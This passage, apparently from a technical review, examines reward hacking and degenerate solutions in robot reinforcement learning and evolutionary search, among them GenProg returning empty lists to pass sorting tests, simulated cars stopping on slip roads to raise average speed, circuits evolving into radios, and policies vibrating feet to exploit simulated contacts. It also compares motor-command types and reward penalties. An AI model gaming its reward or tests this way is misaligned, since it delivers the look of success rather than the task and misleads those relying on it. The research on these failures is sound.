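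An error can also be a systematic part of the reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a theoretical paper about generative models, writes the reward as $r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is what people want, $s$ is a spurious feature that the reward also counts, and $\alpha$ is the weight on $q$. The paper gives an example in which the reward looks predictive in training, yet optimising it makes the outputs worse. Which behaviour scores higher depends on the sizes of $q$ and $s$ as well as on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a robot with $q=1$ and $s=0$ scores 0.9, and one with $q=0$ and $s=10$ scores 1.0.

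These calculations treat candidates as independent draws, which fits random search better than it fits training. Reinforcement learning changes one policy a little at a time, and neighbouring policies share most of their errors. The figures therefore show the direction of the effect but not its size for a particular robot.

### The same bias in robot simulators

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, applied this reasoning to simulators with uncertain physical parameters, such as mass or friction. Let $\hat J_n(\theta)$ be the average return of policy $\theta$ over $n$ simulators with randomly drawn parameters, and let $J(\theta)$ be its average over all the parameters that could be drawn. The simulation optimisation bias is

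$$b = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta J(\theta) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The bias can't be negative, because for any set of simulators drawn, the policy that does best on that set scores at least as well on it as the policy that is best overall. The same holds on average over all draws. The bias is zero only if one policy is best whichever simulators are drawn.

Suppose a floor is equally likely to be slippery or rough. One gait scores 10 on a slippery floor and 0 on a rough one, a second gait has the opposite scores, and a cautious gait scores 6 on both. An engineer who trains on a single simulated floor gets a specialist that scores 10 on that floor. On an unknown floor the specialist averages 5, while the cautious gait averages 6. The bias is the specialist's training score minus the best average score available, or 10 − 6 = 4, even though the simulator was equally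 likely to err in either direction.

The bias shrinks as training covers more simulators, but sometimes slowly. In an example from Muratore and colleagues, a catapult on either Mars or Venus should throw a person as low as possible. After 30 draws of the planet, the bias was still about 0.9 metres of height.

They also trained policies for a real machine that tilts a plate to bring a rolling ball to its centre. The policies set the voltages of two motors, and each trial lasted four seconds. Policies trained on one fixed set of parameters failed in all but two trials, while those trained on varied parameters succeeded in most. This is good evidence that training fitted the fixed-parameter policies too closely to one simulator, but, like the first Minitaur policy's fall, it doesn't show that they had found an exploit.

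The formula also assumes that the real robot is another draw from the same set of simulators, so it doesn't account for any effect that none of them models, such as the gap between gear teeth.

### Which policies are easier to reach

Lehman and colleagues note that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" than doing the task. One of their examples is GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolution. It had to fix a number-sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

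An experiment with real robots comes closer to measuring how easy a solution is to reach. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. Each had two light sensors, and evolution set how strongly each sensor drove each wheel. In the textbook solution, each wheel responds to the sensor on the opposite side. This needs a delicate balance, because the robot must keep alternating between slight left and right turns. Many of the evolved robots instead approached the light in a series of spins.

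Watson and Ficici found that spinning took up an extremely large part of the search space and the textbook solution a tiny one. If one kind of solution occupies 100 times as much space as another, a random starting point is 100 times as likely to land in it. The case supports the claim that search tends to find solutions that are easy to reach, but spinning was not a degenerate solution. It was a welcome surprise, because the spinning robots worked better at high speed and got stuck in corners less often.

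The best evidence against the premise comes from Pan and colleagues, who trained policies in *Riverraid* and in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, none of which involved a legged robot. They mainly varied network size, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size.

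In one traffic task, a policy set the acceleration of self-driving cars joining a motorway and was rewarded for average speed as a proxy for short journeys. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the cars on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. In this task, the intended behaviour was easier to find than the loophole, which required a more capable policy.

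Pan and colleagues also varied three other things, each in one environment:

| What they increased | Where | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the acceleration command | traffic | roughly constant | fell |
| Rate of testing for infection | pandemic | similar | fell slightly |
| Training time | *Riverraid* | rose | rose at first, then fell |

In the *Riverraid* row, more training time made the proxy harmful. This proxy penalised jerky movement too lightly, and it was one of the four that larger networks had not made harmful. The precision of commands also matters for robots, although rounding a car's acceleration is very different from choosing between torques and joint positions.

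Some of the falls in true reward are better explained by information missing from the proxy than by loopholes. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both infections and restrictions low on average. The true reward was lower because strict rules without visible illness are unpopular, and the proxy didn't include that unpopularity. Laidlaw and colleagues later also saw cars trained on average speed park on the on-ramps. This confirms the parking but not the sudden drops, because their experiment wasn't about network size.

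The third premise is therefore too narrow. Training can return an unwanted policy because it is easy to reach, or because it scores higher than the intended policy and the search is strong enough to find it. A stronger search should find the intended movement instead of a loophole that is easy to reach but scores lower, but it is more likely to find a loophole that scores higher, as happened with the cars. The box surfing in hide-and-seek also appeared late in training.

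### A search that broke the simulator

The well-known story that a well-tuned learning algorithm broke MuJoCo comes from *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021). The algorithm learns to predict how a simulated body will move and uses the predictions to plan its commands. Its results depend on many settings, including how far ahead it plans. Experts usually choose these settings by hand, but Zhang and colleagues used a program to tune them.

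One test body was HalfCheetah, a flat, two-legged runner that earns reward for forward speed. Automatic tuning far outperformed the expert's settings, and the paper describes one result as "so successful" that it broke the simulator. During testing, the runner triggered a bug in MuJoCo that caused a numerical overflow. The failure was in MuJoCo, which stood in for the real world in this experiment, not in the learned predictions.

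So the story is true, and it fits the idea that a stronger search finds flaws a weaker one misses. *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an essay by one of the paper's co-authors, treats it as a case of over-optimisation and notes that it is now on the public list of specification gaming examples. But the paper presents the overflow as a consequence of the runner's success, and doesn't show that the overflow earned any reward, as a simulator exploit would have to.

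### How much room the search has

Some writers on AI safety argue that the important thing about a training method is how much room it leaves the search, and that it matters little whether the method counts as reinforcement learning. For example, a two-legged robot might be rewarded only for reaching the top of a mountain 15 kilometres away. If training somehow succeeded, the robot might walk, crawl or use an error in the simulated physics to launch itself, because the reward doesn't favour any of these over the others. A reward that corrects the placement of every toe would leave far fewer possibilities.

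By the same argument, training with the distant reward would almost never succeed, just as Popov's arm at first learned nothing when it was rewarded only for stacking bricks. Methods that work in practice need guidance, such as intermediate rewards or examples to copy, which also limits the solutions they can find. On this view, the searches with the most room for strange solutions are mostly impractical.

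Critics reply that a search can have enough structure to work and still surprise its designers. For example, MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess through self-play, uses a highly structured search, yet nobody could have predicted its strategies from its code. Defenders of the argument accept this but distinguish a program's strategies from its scope, since even MuZero's unforeseen moves are still moves on the board.

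For robots trained in simulation, the critics have the stronger argument. Limiting a robot's commands doesn't constrain the results as well as limiting a chess program to legal moves, because a simulator can make numerical errors and the rules of chess contain none. A simulated leg that stays within every torque limit can still gain energy from a bad contact calculation. Guidance can also create new loopholes, as the progress reward did for the simulated bicycle that rode in circles.

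How much room a method has to search matters more than which method it is. *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* similarly argues that the more levers a system can pull, the more likely it is that one has a large effect nobody wanted.

### Evolution and reinforcement learning as searches

Researchers in digital evolution and reinforcement learning have each described their own method as unusually prone to finding loopholes. Lehman and colleagues write that mis-specified fitness functions are probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users. Dharna and colleagues call models trained with reinforcement learning "exceptionally prone" to hacking their objectives. Both methods need only a score from the simulator, so neither is better than the other at detecting absurd movements.

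Reinforcement learning and evolution use the score differently. Reinforcement learning can credit individual commands, so once a policy happens to make an error that raises its score, training can refine the movement command by command. Evolution can't do that, but it can keep a change that temporarily lowers the score. In an experiment with self-copying programs, about half the populations evolved a difficult logical operation, and some got there through harmful mutations. Two of those mutations had halved the program's fitness. Keeping such changes could help evolution reach an exploit that requires a period of low scores first.

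PPO adds random variation to its commands during training, which should disrupt any exploit that depends on perfect timing. Evolution randomly changes the controller itself and favours solutions that survive such changes. Lehman and colleagues describe evolved computer programs that filled up with useless code, because mutations in such code do no damage. Both methods should therefore find broad flaws more often than fragile ones, although this is inferred from how they work, not measured.

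The closest thing to a comparison between evolutionary and gradient-based methods comes from *Q\*bert*, a video game often used to test reinforcement learning. A team at the University of Freiburg trained a player with evolution strategies, a simple evolutionary method. The player found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without starting the second, while the platforms blinked and points kept accumulating. It scored nearly a million points, up from a previous best published score of about 24,000. The game's original developers had not known of the bug. This doesn't show that evolution is better at finding bugs, because it was one lucky discovery and the team did not run a gradient-based method under the same conditions.

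The robot stories are an even poorer basis for comparing evolution with reinforcement learning. In many of the best-known evolutionary cases, including the falling towers and the vibrating soft robots, evolution designed the body as well as the controller. Reinforcement learning usually trains a policy for a fixed body, so it can't produce a taller robot that falls further. A fair test would use both methods to train the same robot on the same reward in the same simulator, and count the degenerate solutions.

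### Search on real hardware

Replacing the simulator with a real machine removes false physics, but the search still selects for score. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm connected ten real transistors. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls steadily, in this case 25,000 times a second. Electronic switches on the board could connect the transistors in a huge number of ways, and a computer measured each circuit's output.

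A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so at first evolution had nothing to select. To give credit for partial progress, Layzell also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise. With this reward, 10 of 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating. They had become radio receivers that amplified signals from nearby computers, using the copper tracks on the circuit board as an unintended aerial. The signals were steady enough during the two milliseconds of measurement to score well. Because the circuits were physical, this was reward hacking and not a simulator exploit. The fitness function rewarded a strong signal regardless of its source.

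Even circuits that did the intended job could depend on incidental features of the laboratory. In earlier experiments, some had used the oscilloscope that measured them as a path to earth and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency of a typical circuit by as much as 30 per cent. A robot trained in one room on one floor could come to rely on its surroundings in the same way.

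*Setting ourselves up for exploitation* argues that the physical world still prevents some of the most extreme exploits, because bodies move far more slowly than computers calculate. This also limits how many candidates a search can try. Layzell's board needed less than a millisecond to set up a circuit, five milliseconds to let it settle and two to measure it, so it could in principle test about 125 circuits a second. A walking robot with 20-second episodes can complete at most three episodes a minute.

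## How the choice of motor command affects the outcome

Unwanted solutions also appeared in Layzell's radio circuits, the hide-and-seek players and the self-driving cars, none of which had joints to control. Low-level motor control is therefore not necessary for a degenerate solution, but it could still make one more likely. Whether it does is hard to say because "low-level" covers three properties that engineers can change separately: how many independent commands the policy gives, how fast the commands can change, and whether a feedback loop outside the policy corrects errors between commands.

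### Commands, rates and feedback

The humanoid in the walking reward example has 17 motors and an episode lasts up to 1,000 time steps, so its policy outputs up to 17,000 numbers per episode. A policy that requested a walking velocity once a second, using three numbers each time, would output 45 in the same 15 seconds. Each independent command adds possible movements, both wanted and unwanted. Bora's humanoid could twist its waist to the limit only because the policy controlled the waist. Locking that joint would have prevented the twist, but it would also have prevented the robot from using its waist to balance.

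How often a policy can change its commands matters most for exploits that depend on vibration. A back-and-forth movement needs at least two commands, so a policy that acts 50 times a second can command vibrations of at most 25 hertz, and one that acts 10 times a second can command at most 5 hertz. A slow policy would have had difficulty producing the fast twitching of Sims's swimmers, but it could still topple a tower. Precision can matter too. Pan's self-driving cars scored worse on the true reward when they could set their acceleration more finely.

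A feedback loop restricts a policy less than one might expect. If a policy commands joint positions through a PD controller, it can still obtain any torque $\tau$ by choosing the right target:

$$q_{\text{des}} = q + \frac{\tau + k_d\,\dot q}{k_p}.$$

*Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) uses this formula to convert recorded torques into position targets. Suppose a joint is at 0.7 radians and moving at 2 radians per second, with a position gain of 20 and a velocity gain of 0.5. For a torque of 5 newton-metres, the target must be 0.7 + (5 + 0.5 × 2)/20 = 1.0 radian, but the joint never has to reach it. Ha and colleagues point out that walking policies typically set targets that the joints never reach, so position policies and torque policies both effectively control torque.

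The PD loop changes what happens between commands. If a foot hits a stone, the motors under a torque policy apply the same torque until the next command, whereas a PD controller changes the torque as soon as the joint departs from its expected path. The loop also changes which behaviours are easy to find. Reda et al. found that a policy that commands joint positions can easily settle into standing still. A constant set of torques usually can't hold a robot upright, so an untrained torque policy is more likely to fall.

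### Thirteen kinds of command on one arm

Aljalbout and colleagues used PPO to train about 250 policies for a Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. The tasks were to move the hand to a given point and to push a wooden box to a goal. Every policy acted 60 times a second and the number of commands varied little, so the policies differed mainly in what their output numbers represented.

The simplest commands were joint torques. The other twelve kinds specified a position or a velocity, either for each joint or for the hand in space (a Cartesian command). Each of these four quantities could be given as an absolute target, a step from the measured value, or a step from the previous target.

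The team trained five policies for each kind of command and each task, and tested the best three on the real arm. The last column shows the share of commands in the reaching task that would have broken the arm's limits on velocity, acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). All figures are percentages.

| Command | Reaching, simulation | Reaching, robot | Pushing, simulation | Pushing, robot | Commands over the limits |
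|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | 100 | 64 | 40 | not run | 22 |
| Joint position, absolute | 100 | 6 | 87 | 4 | 100 |
| Joint position, step from measured | 100 | 86 | 99 | 48 | 14 |
| Joint position, step from last target | 100 | 69 | 90 | 36 | 0 |
| Joint velocity, absolute | 100 | 100 | 97 | 90 | 0 |
| Joint velocity, step from measured | 100 | 97 | 99 | 88 | 13 |
| Joint velocity, step from last target | 100 | 93 | 100 | 96 | 37 |
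| Hand position, absolute | 99 | 25 | 100 | 57 | 26 |
| Hand position, step from measured | 89 | 44 | 99 | 55 | 21 |
| Hand position, step from last target | 100 | 68 | 100 | 73 | 13 |
| Hand velocity, absolute | 100 | 43 | 99 | 73 | 12 |
| Hand velocity, step from measured | 97 | 24 | 99 | 61 | 17 |
| Hand velocity, step from last target | 99 | 58 | 86 | 74 | 4 |

Absolute joint positions performed worst on the robot, probably because the targets jumped. For a joint with a range of 5 radians, an absolute command can move the target by the full 5 radians in a sixtieth of a second, while a step command limited to 2 radians per second can move it by only 0.033. The simulated arm followed these jumps, but the real arm had a filter and a rate limiter that smoothed every kind of command except torque, so it followed different targets from those the policy had trained with. When the team added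 the rate limiter to the simulation, learning deteriorated badly.

This failure may be partly a simulator exploit. In reaching, policies that commanded absolute joint positions earned the highest reward in simulation, but every command they gave would have broken a limit on the real arm. Joint-velocity policies reached all the targets without breaking any limits, so the jumps in joint position weren't necessary for success. The jumps may have earned extra reward through speed, but the study doesn't isolate that effect. Broken limits also don't explain all the results, since 66 per cent of absolute joint-velocity commands in pushing broke a limit and 90 per cent of the robot's attempts still succeeded.

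Torque policies reached the target in 64 per cent of attempts on the real robot. For pushing, where the hand moves close to a hard table, the policies were too jerky to run safely. The team tried extra penalties and a higher command rate, but neither produced a policy they were willing to run on the robot.

Aljalbout and colleagues attribute the larger gap between simulation and reality under torque control to its lack of a low-level feedback loop. They recorded commands on the real arm, replayed them in simulation without the policy, and measured how far the simulated joints strayed from the real ones. The error was 0.52 radians for torque commands and 0.03 radians for absolute joint velocity commands. The test puts torque control at a disadvantage because it removes the policy, which is a torque-controlled arm's only source of feedback. The results show how much the simulated and real arms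 differ, but not how well a torque policy could have corrected the difference.

Commands for the hand are more abstract than commands for the joints, but they transferred to the real robot less well than joint velocity commands. In reaching, the six hand commands succeeded in 24 to 68 per cent of real attempts, compared with 93 to 100 per cent for the three kinds of joint velocity. This difference wasn't evident in simulation, where absolute hand velocity performed best overall. Hand commands pass through an additional feedback loop, and the researchers suggest that a loop helps only if it behaves similarly in simulation and reality.

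Researchers have identified two better predictors of transfer: whether the command sets a velocity instead of a position, and how closely the arm can follow its targets from one step to the next.

### Full force in both directions

Policies that can choose any torque within a range often just switch between full force in one direction and full force in the other, which control engineers call bang-bang control. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) tested how much performance a policy loses when it is restricted to bang-bang control. A standard policy draws each command from a bell curve. They replaced the curve with a weighted coin toss between the minimum and maximum, and trained both versions with four learning algorithms on simulated bodies that included a cheetah, a dog and a humanoid.

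Policies that could only command full force in either direction generally scored about as well as standard ones. The standard policies also favoured these extremes on their own, especially on a two-legged walker and a four-legged runner. Even with only two commands per motor, a body with 17 motors has $2^{17}$, or 131,072, possible combinations at each step.

Extreme commands also make a policy explore more widely, which could have hidden a weakness in its final behaviour. To reduce the need for exploration, the team trained new policies to copy finished standard ones. The copies restricted to two command values did well on every body tested except the humanoid.

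Optimal control theory predicts this behaviour when effort is free. Consider one command $a$ between −1 and 1 that affects the robot's situation $s$ linearly, $\dot s = f(s) + g(s)\,a$. The reward per unit of time is $r(s) - c(a)$, where $c$ is the cost of effort. By a result called Pontryagin's maximum principle, the best command at every moment maximises

$$\sigma a - c(a), \qquad \sigma = p^{\top} g(s),$$

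where $p$ measures how much a small change in the situation is worth in later reward. The number $\sigma$ is therefore the value of one more unit of command. The answer depends on the cost:

| Cost of effort | Best command |
|---|---|
| none | full force in the direction of $\sigma$ |
| $\lvert a\rvert$, like fuel | nothing if $\lvert\sigma\rvert < 1$, full force if $\lvert\sigma\rvert > 1$ |
| $a^2$, like energy | $\sigma/2$, up to full force |

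If there is no penalty on effort, any motor command that improves the outcome improves it most at full force. Intermediate commands are best only if the penalty grows faster than the benefit, as a squared penalty does.

The example walking reward has a weak squared penalty of $0.1a^2$ for each motor, and commands are limited to 0.4. If each unit of command adds $\sigma$ points of later reward, the best command is $5\sigma$, which reaches the limit at $\sigma = 0.08$. At that point, a full-force command adds 0.032 points of later reward, as much as walking 0.026 metres per second faster for one step. Whenever a full-force command would add more than this, it is the best choice.

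The theory assumes continuous time and no randomness, but Seyde and colleagues found their simulated time steps short enough for the theory to be a good approximation. The effect of a penalty was clear in one of their tasks, where the standard policy used full force to swing up a pole on a cart and almost no force to balance it.

The inertia of a simulated body smooths out most of the switching. Suppose a joint has a moment of inertia of 0.1 kilogram-metres squared, and its torque switches between +20 and −20 newton-metres every 20 milliseconds. The joint accelerates at 200 radians per second squared, but it moves only 0.02 radians, about one degree, each way. On video it would look almost still. Seyde and colleagues suggest that this smoothing partly explains why their two-valued policies handled delayed, noisy and missing sensor readings as well as standard policies did.

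Bang-bang control can arise even when the simulated physics is accurate. If a designer wants motors that last but leaves wear out of the reward, bang-bang control can be the correct optimum of the reward as written, which makes it reward hacking. The same argument applies to torque and to any other limited command with a roughly linear effect, including a requested walking speed.

### Letting the policy choose the stiffness

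A policy can also adjust the stiffness of the feedback loop. Bogdanovic and colleagues compared three policies on their hopping leg: one commanded torques, one commanded positions with fixed gains, and one commanded both a position and a stiffness for each joint. The third policy did not do worst, even though it gives twice as many commands as the others, which suggests that the number of commands is not what matters most.

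In a test with a hopping leg, the reward favoured height and penalised hard impacts, and the ground rose or fell by up to 5 centimetres during hopping. In 100 training runs each, policies that could vary the leg's stiffness succeeded more often than policies with the best fixed gain, and the best variable-stiffness policies scored higher than any with fixed gains. Those top policies made the leg soft just before landing and stiff for the push-off. Policies that commanded torque failed completely. Because they never found a high score, this was a failure of search and not a degenerate solution.

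The extra freedom created a new problem, because many pairs of stiffness and target produce the same torque. A joint at rest produces 2 newton-metres with a stiffness of 10 and a target 0.2 radians away, or with a stiffness of 2 and a target 1 radian away. If something then moves the joint 0.1 radians towards the target, the torque falls to 1 in the first case but only to 1.8 in the second. The pairs earn the same reward as long as everything goes as expected, so training may produce a controller that uses a pair poorly suited to unexpected disturbances.

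The researchers' penalty for untrackable commands settles the choice:

$$r_{\text{track}} = -k\,\lVert q_{\text{des},t} - q_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

One penalty measures the gap between each target position and the position the joint reaches one step later, so it is zero if the joint arrives. A penalty based on the current position would discourage all movement. With the next-step penalty, the variable-stiffness policy kept its targets close to the leg's actual path. The fixed-gain policy hardly changed, because it can push hard only by setting a target far away.

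All six policies tested on the real leg hopped on the first attempt. Fixed gains of 6 or more made the leg unstable, but the policy that varied its gains stayed stable with gains of up to 10 because it raised them only when needed. It also lost the least height when moved from simulation to the real leg, where it jumped higher than any earlier controller.

In a second task, a simulated arm had to wipe a table in circles with constant force. The variable-stiffness policy again did best, most clearly when the table's height varied. The torque policy kept losing contact, and the fixed-gain policy pressed with a rapidly oscillating force. Bogdanovic and colleagues still recommend fixed gains for movement without contact.

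### A benchmark with a camera

In June 2026, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, repeated part of the arm comparison with policies that see through a camera on the robot's wrist. The same model of arm had to pick up a small block or push it as far as possible within a marked area. In simulation, all four kinds of command picked up the block in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts. The real arm separated them:

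| Command | Picking, robot | Median distance pushed, robot | Median jerk when picking (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocity | 100% | 0.405 m | 16 |
| Joint position, step | 100% | 0.104 m | 53 |
| Hand pose, step | 42% | 0.050 m | 27 |
| Hand velocity | 0% | 0.000 m | 25 |

Azimi and colleagues trace the failures of hand commands to inverse kinematics, the calculation that converts a hand position into joint angles. If the real arm's links differ slightly from the model, every converted target is slightly wrong. Near certain arm postures, the calculation also produces very abrupt joint movements that simulated motors can perform but real ones can't. Joint velocity commands gave the smoothest motion, probably because adding up many small velocity steps to get a position averages out rapid changes in the commands.

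These results support the earlier arm study, but they rest on 12 picking attempts per command, all with one policy that the team had chosen as the better of two on the robot. The team also rescaled the commands for the real arm, cutting joint velocities for picking to a fifth of their size in training and slightly enlarging the joint-position steps, so part of the difference may come from tuning. Pushing attempts with joint velocity had a median of eight collisions, compared with none for joint-position steps.

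The team tried torque commands but dropped them because they were harder to train with and unstable in simulation. However, the paper's survey of earlier work cites two walking studies in which torque commands outperformed joint position commands.

### Torque against position in walking robots

Kim, Berseth and colleagues (2023), in *Torque-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task-and-Robot Agnostic Learning on Bipedal Robots*, trained one policy that commands joint positions and another that commands joint torques for TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100-kilogram two-legged robot. The real robot walked on flat ground with either policy. With the position policy it stamped, and its feet hit the ground with a force of about 1,800 newtons, compared with less than 1,400 in simulation. With the torque policy, the impact forces were about the same on the real robot as in simulation.

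The researchers then put a board one centimetre high in the robot's path. Neither policy had been trained with this obstacle. Under position control, the foot touched down early, the PD controller pushed harder to reach its target, and the robot lost its balance. Under torque control, the robot walked over the board. Both results occurred in simulation and on the physical robot.

In a further test in simulation, Kim and colleagues retrained the position policy with softer and softer gains and ran each version over the board at 25 walking speeds.

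| Controller | Runs without a fall, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Position, 1/8 of the default gain | 15 |
| Position, 1/16 | 18 |
| Position, 1/32 | 22 |
| Position, 1/64 | 22 |
| Position, 1/128 | 25 |
| Torque | 25 |

With a very soft PD controller, an unexpected joint movement hardly changes the torque, so position control becomes almost the same as torque control. Torque control's advantage in this test was its softness, which a position policy could match.

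In tests without the board and with the robot's physical parameters varied at random, the torque policy stayed upright with 74 per cent of 4,870 parameter sets, slightly more than the position policy's 71 per cent. The position policy coped better with errors in mass and motor strength, while the torque policy coped better with errors in leg length, which affect the moment at which a foot lands.

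In the other study, by Chen and colleagues, a torque policy for the four-legged A1 transferred to the real robot with no more difficulty than a position policy. When the researchers kicked the standing robot downwards, it fell at the second kick under position control but withstood three under torque control. This was a single demonstration, and the torque policy also acted 200 times a second rather than 50 and was trained with a different version of the reward. In a simulated comparison with a shared reward, the torque policy learned more slowly at first but eventually reached a higher reward. The position policies in that comparison used gains of 40 to 80, which made them at least twice as stiff as the one on the real robot.

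*Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL* (2016), an older simulation study, compared torques, muscle activations, joint angles and joint velocities on two-dimensional walkers. Its results favoured joint-angle and joint-velocity commands, whose local feedback could strongly affect learning, robustness and the quality of the motion. Chen and colleagues object that the study compared torques and positions at the same rate, although torque policies need to act more often. However, Kim's torque policy also worked on the real robot at 62.5 commands a second, about the rate in the arm study.

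### What would reconcile the results

The arm and walking studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Torque also beat absolute joint position on the arm, by 64 per cent to 6 per cent in reaching. The three kinds of joint velocity (93 to 100 per cent) and joint positions given as steps from the measured angle (86 per cent) beat torque there by the widest margins, but neither walking study tested them. The position commands also differed between studies, since Chen's policy commanded modest offsets from a standing posture, while Aljalbout's could move the target across the joint's whole range at once.

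The rewards differed too. In Kim's study, half of the largest possible reward came from imitating a recorded or hand-made movement, and another third from smooth motion and small forces. Such a reward strongly discourages jerky torques, whichever command the policy uses. The rewards probably don't explain the whole difference, because extra penalties didn't make the pushing arm safe.

Stiffness could account for much of the remaining difference between motor commands. Bronars and colleagues used joint-position commands throughout and varied only the gains. In simulation, reinforcement learning solved all seven of their tasks, including making a humanoid walk and a hand turn a cube, at each of four extreme combinations of stiffness and damping, as long as they retuned how the policy's output set the targets. The robot's overall stiffness also depended on the reward. A policy with soft gains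 held its pose firmly when the reward was strict, and one with stiff gains gave way when the reward was lenient.

On a real Franka arm, controllers with high stiffness and damping gains transferred worst, usually because the arm began to oscillate rapidly, even though the simulation matched those controllers most closely. They were stable when following smooth commands and shook only with the policy in the loop, probably because a stiff controller turns a small error into a large torque and the policy then reacts to the resulting motion. Across all gain settings, 21.8 per cent of trials ended in jitter at 100 commands a second, compared with 5.0 per cent at 10.

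This fits the hard landings of Kim's robot and the instability of Bogdanovic's leg at high gains, but Aljalbout and colleagues suggest increasing stiffness to follow targets closely and so improve transfer. Training can also make a position policy less fragile. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), random disturbances to the joint torques during training helped position policies cope with unfamiliar motors and contacts, though their performance still depended on the gains.

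Differences in the low-level controller may explain the conflicting results for hand commands. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy that commanded hand poses ten times a second did much better than versions with joint-space control. Its controller converted errors in the hand's pose directly into joint torques 500 times a second. Replacing that controller with inverse kinematics and a joint PD controller, as Azimi's team had used for its hand-pose steps, sharply reduced performance.

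The effect of the motor command also depends on the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Skills Using Compliant Movement Primitives*, Spector and Zacksenhouse (2020) argue that pressing with a constant force is simple to command at the hand but complicated at the joints. Their peg-insertion policy, which sets the stiffness of the hand's movement, performed about as well on a real arm as in simulation.

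*Action Space Design in Reinforcement Learning for Robot Motor Skills* (Eßer, Margolis and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the effect of the command type to how the robot moves before it has learned anything and to what happens between commands. The Lamarr Institute's summary of the work, *Action Space Design*, adds that two robots with the same locomotion goal can work best with opposite types of command, and that a good policy trained with one type can often be used to train a policy that uses another. If so, the command type mainly affects what training finds rather than what the robot can do.

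These experiments measure success, falls, tracking errors or jitter, but none of them counts degenerate solutions. A direct test would train the same robot on the same reward many times, changing only the number of commands, their rate or the feedback loop, and tuning each version with equal effort. People who didn't know which version they were watching would then judge how many of the high-scoring policies moved as intended.

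## What rules out degenerate movement, and at what cost

Engineers have several ways to prevent degenerate movement while leaving the policy in control of the joints. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) compares two of them on the four-legged A1. Some policies earned reward only for matching a requested velocity. Others also had either 13 hand-written terms from Rudin's reward, most of them penalties, or a bonus for moving like a recorded German Shepherd. The table gives speeds in metres per second and the cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed.

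| Reward | Speed when asked for 0.4 | Speed when asked for 1.6 | Cost of transport at 0.4 | Cost of transport at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity only | 0.42 | 1.61 | 14.03 | 5.18 |
| Velocity and penalties | 0.41 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| Velocity and dog movement | 0.36 | 1.52 | 1.07 | 1.12 |

The velocity-only policy followed the speed command most closely at three of the four speeds tested. But it moved the robot by vibrating its feet violently against the ground, which exploited errors in the simulated contacts, and the team considered it too dangerous to run on a real robot. Both additions cut energy use to a fraction of the velocity-only policy's, but the robot usually followed the speed command slightly less closely.

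### Penalties on energy and abrupt commands

A penalty puts a price on something the main reward ignores. Common ones charge for torque, mechanical power and changes of command:

$$-w_1\sum_i \tau_i^2,\qquad -w_2\sum_i|\tau_i\,\dot q_i|,\qquad -w_3\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert^2.$$

Here $i$ runs over the joints, and the designer chooses the weights $w$. The effect of jitter differs between these penalties. In the bang-bang example, the joint's torque flips between +20 and −20 newton-metres every 20 milliseconds. The torque penalty is the same as for a steady 20 newton-metres. The joint's speed averages 1 radian per second, so the power penalty is based on 20 watts. Each flip adds to the command penalty, but steady force adds nothing.

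Under the example walking reward, a humanoid that flips all 17 commands between 0.4 and −0.4 from one step to the next loses only 0.27 points per step. Penalising the squared change in each command with a weight of 0.1 would subtract another 0.1 × 17 × 0.8², or 1.09 points, which is nearly the reward for walking at 1 metre per second.

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tried to get natural movement from an energy penalty alone. Their reward for the A1 was

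$$r = 20\,v^* - 20\,|v_x - v^*| - v_y^2 - \omega^2 - 0.04\,\boldsymbol\tau\cdot\dot{\mathbf q},$$

where $v^*$ is the target speed, $v_y$ the sideways speed and $\omega$ the turning rate. A robot that stands still scores 0. One that walks at exactly the target speed scores $20v^*$ minus 0.04 times its power, so walking is worthwhile at any speed if it takes less than 500 joules per metre.

The team trained a separate policy for each of three speeds. The robot walked at 0.375 metres per second, trotted at 0.9 and bounded at 1.5, although the reward did not specify a gait. The real A1 placed its feet in the same order as the simulated one. Compared with a conventional controller that followed preset foot timings, the learned policies used 65 per cent less energy per metre when walking, 47 per cent less when trotting and 3 per cent less when bounding. Without the energy term in the reward, all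 the policies made the robot tap its feet rapidly, which could burn out real motors.

The energy term in this formula has no absolute value, so the energy a joint absorbs when braking offsets the energy it uses when pushing. The jittering joint described above would therefore incur no penalty on average. Tapping feet are still penalized, because they lose energy at every impact and the motors have to replace it. If the simulated ground returns too much energy, a policy could gain reward by braking.

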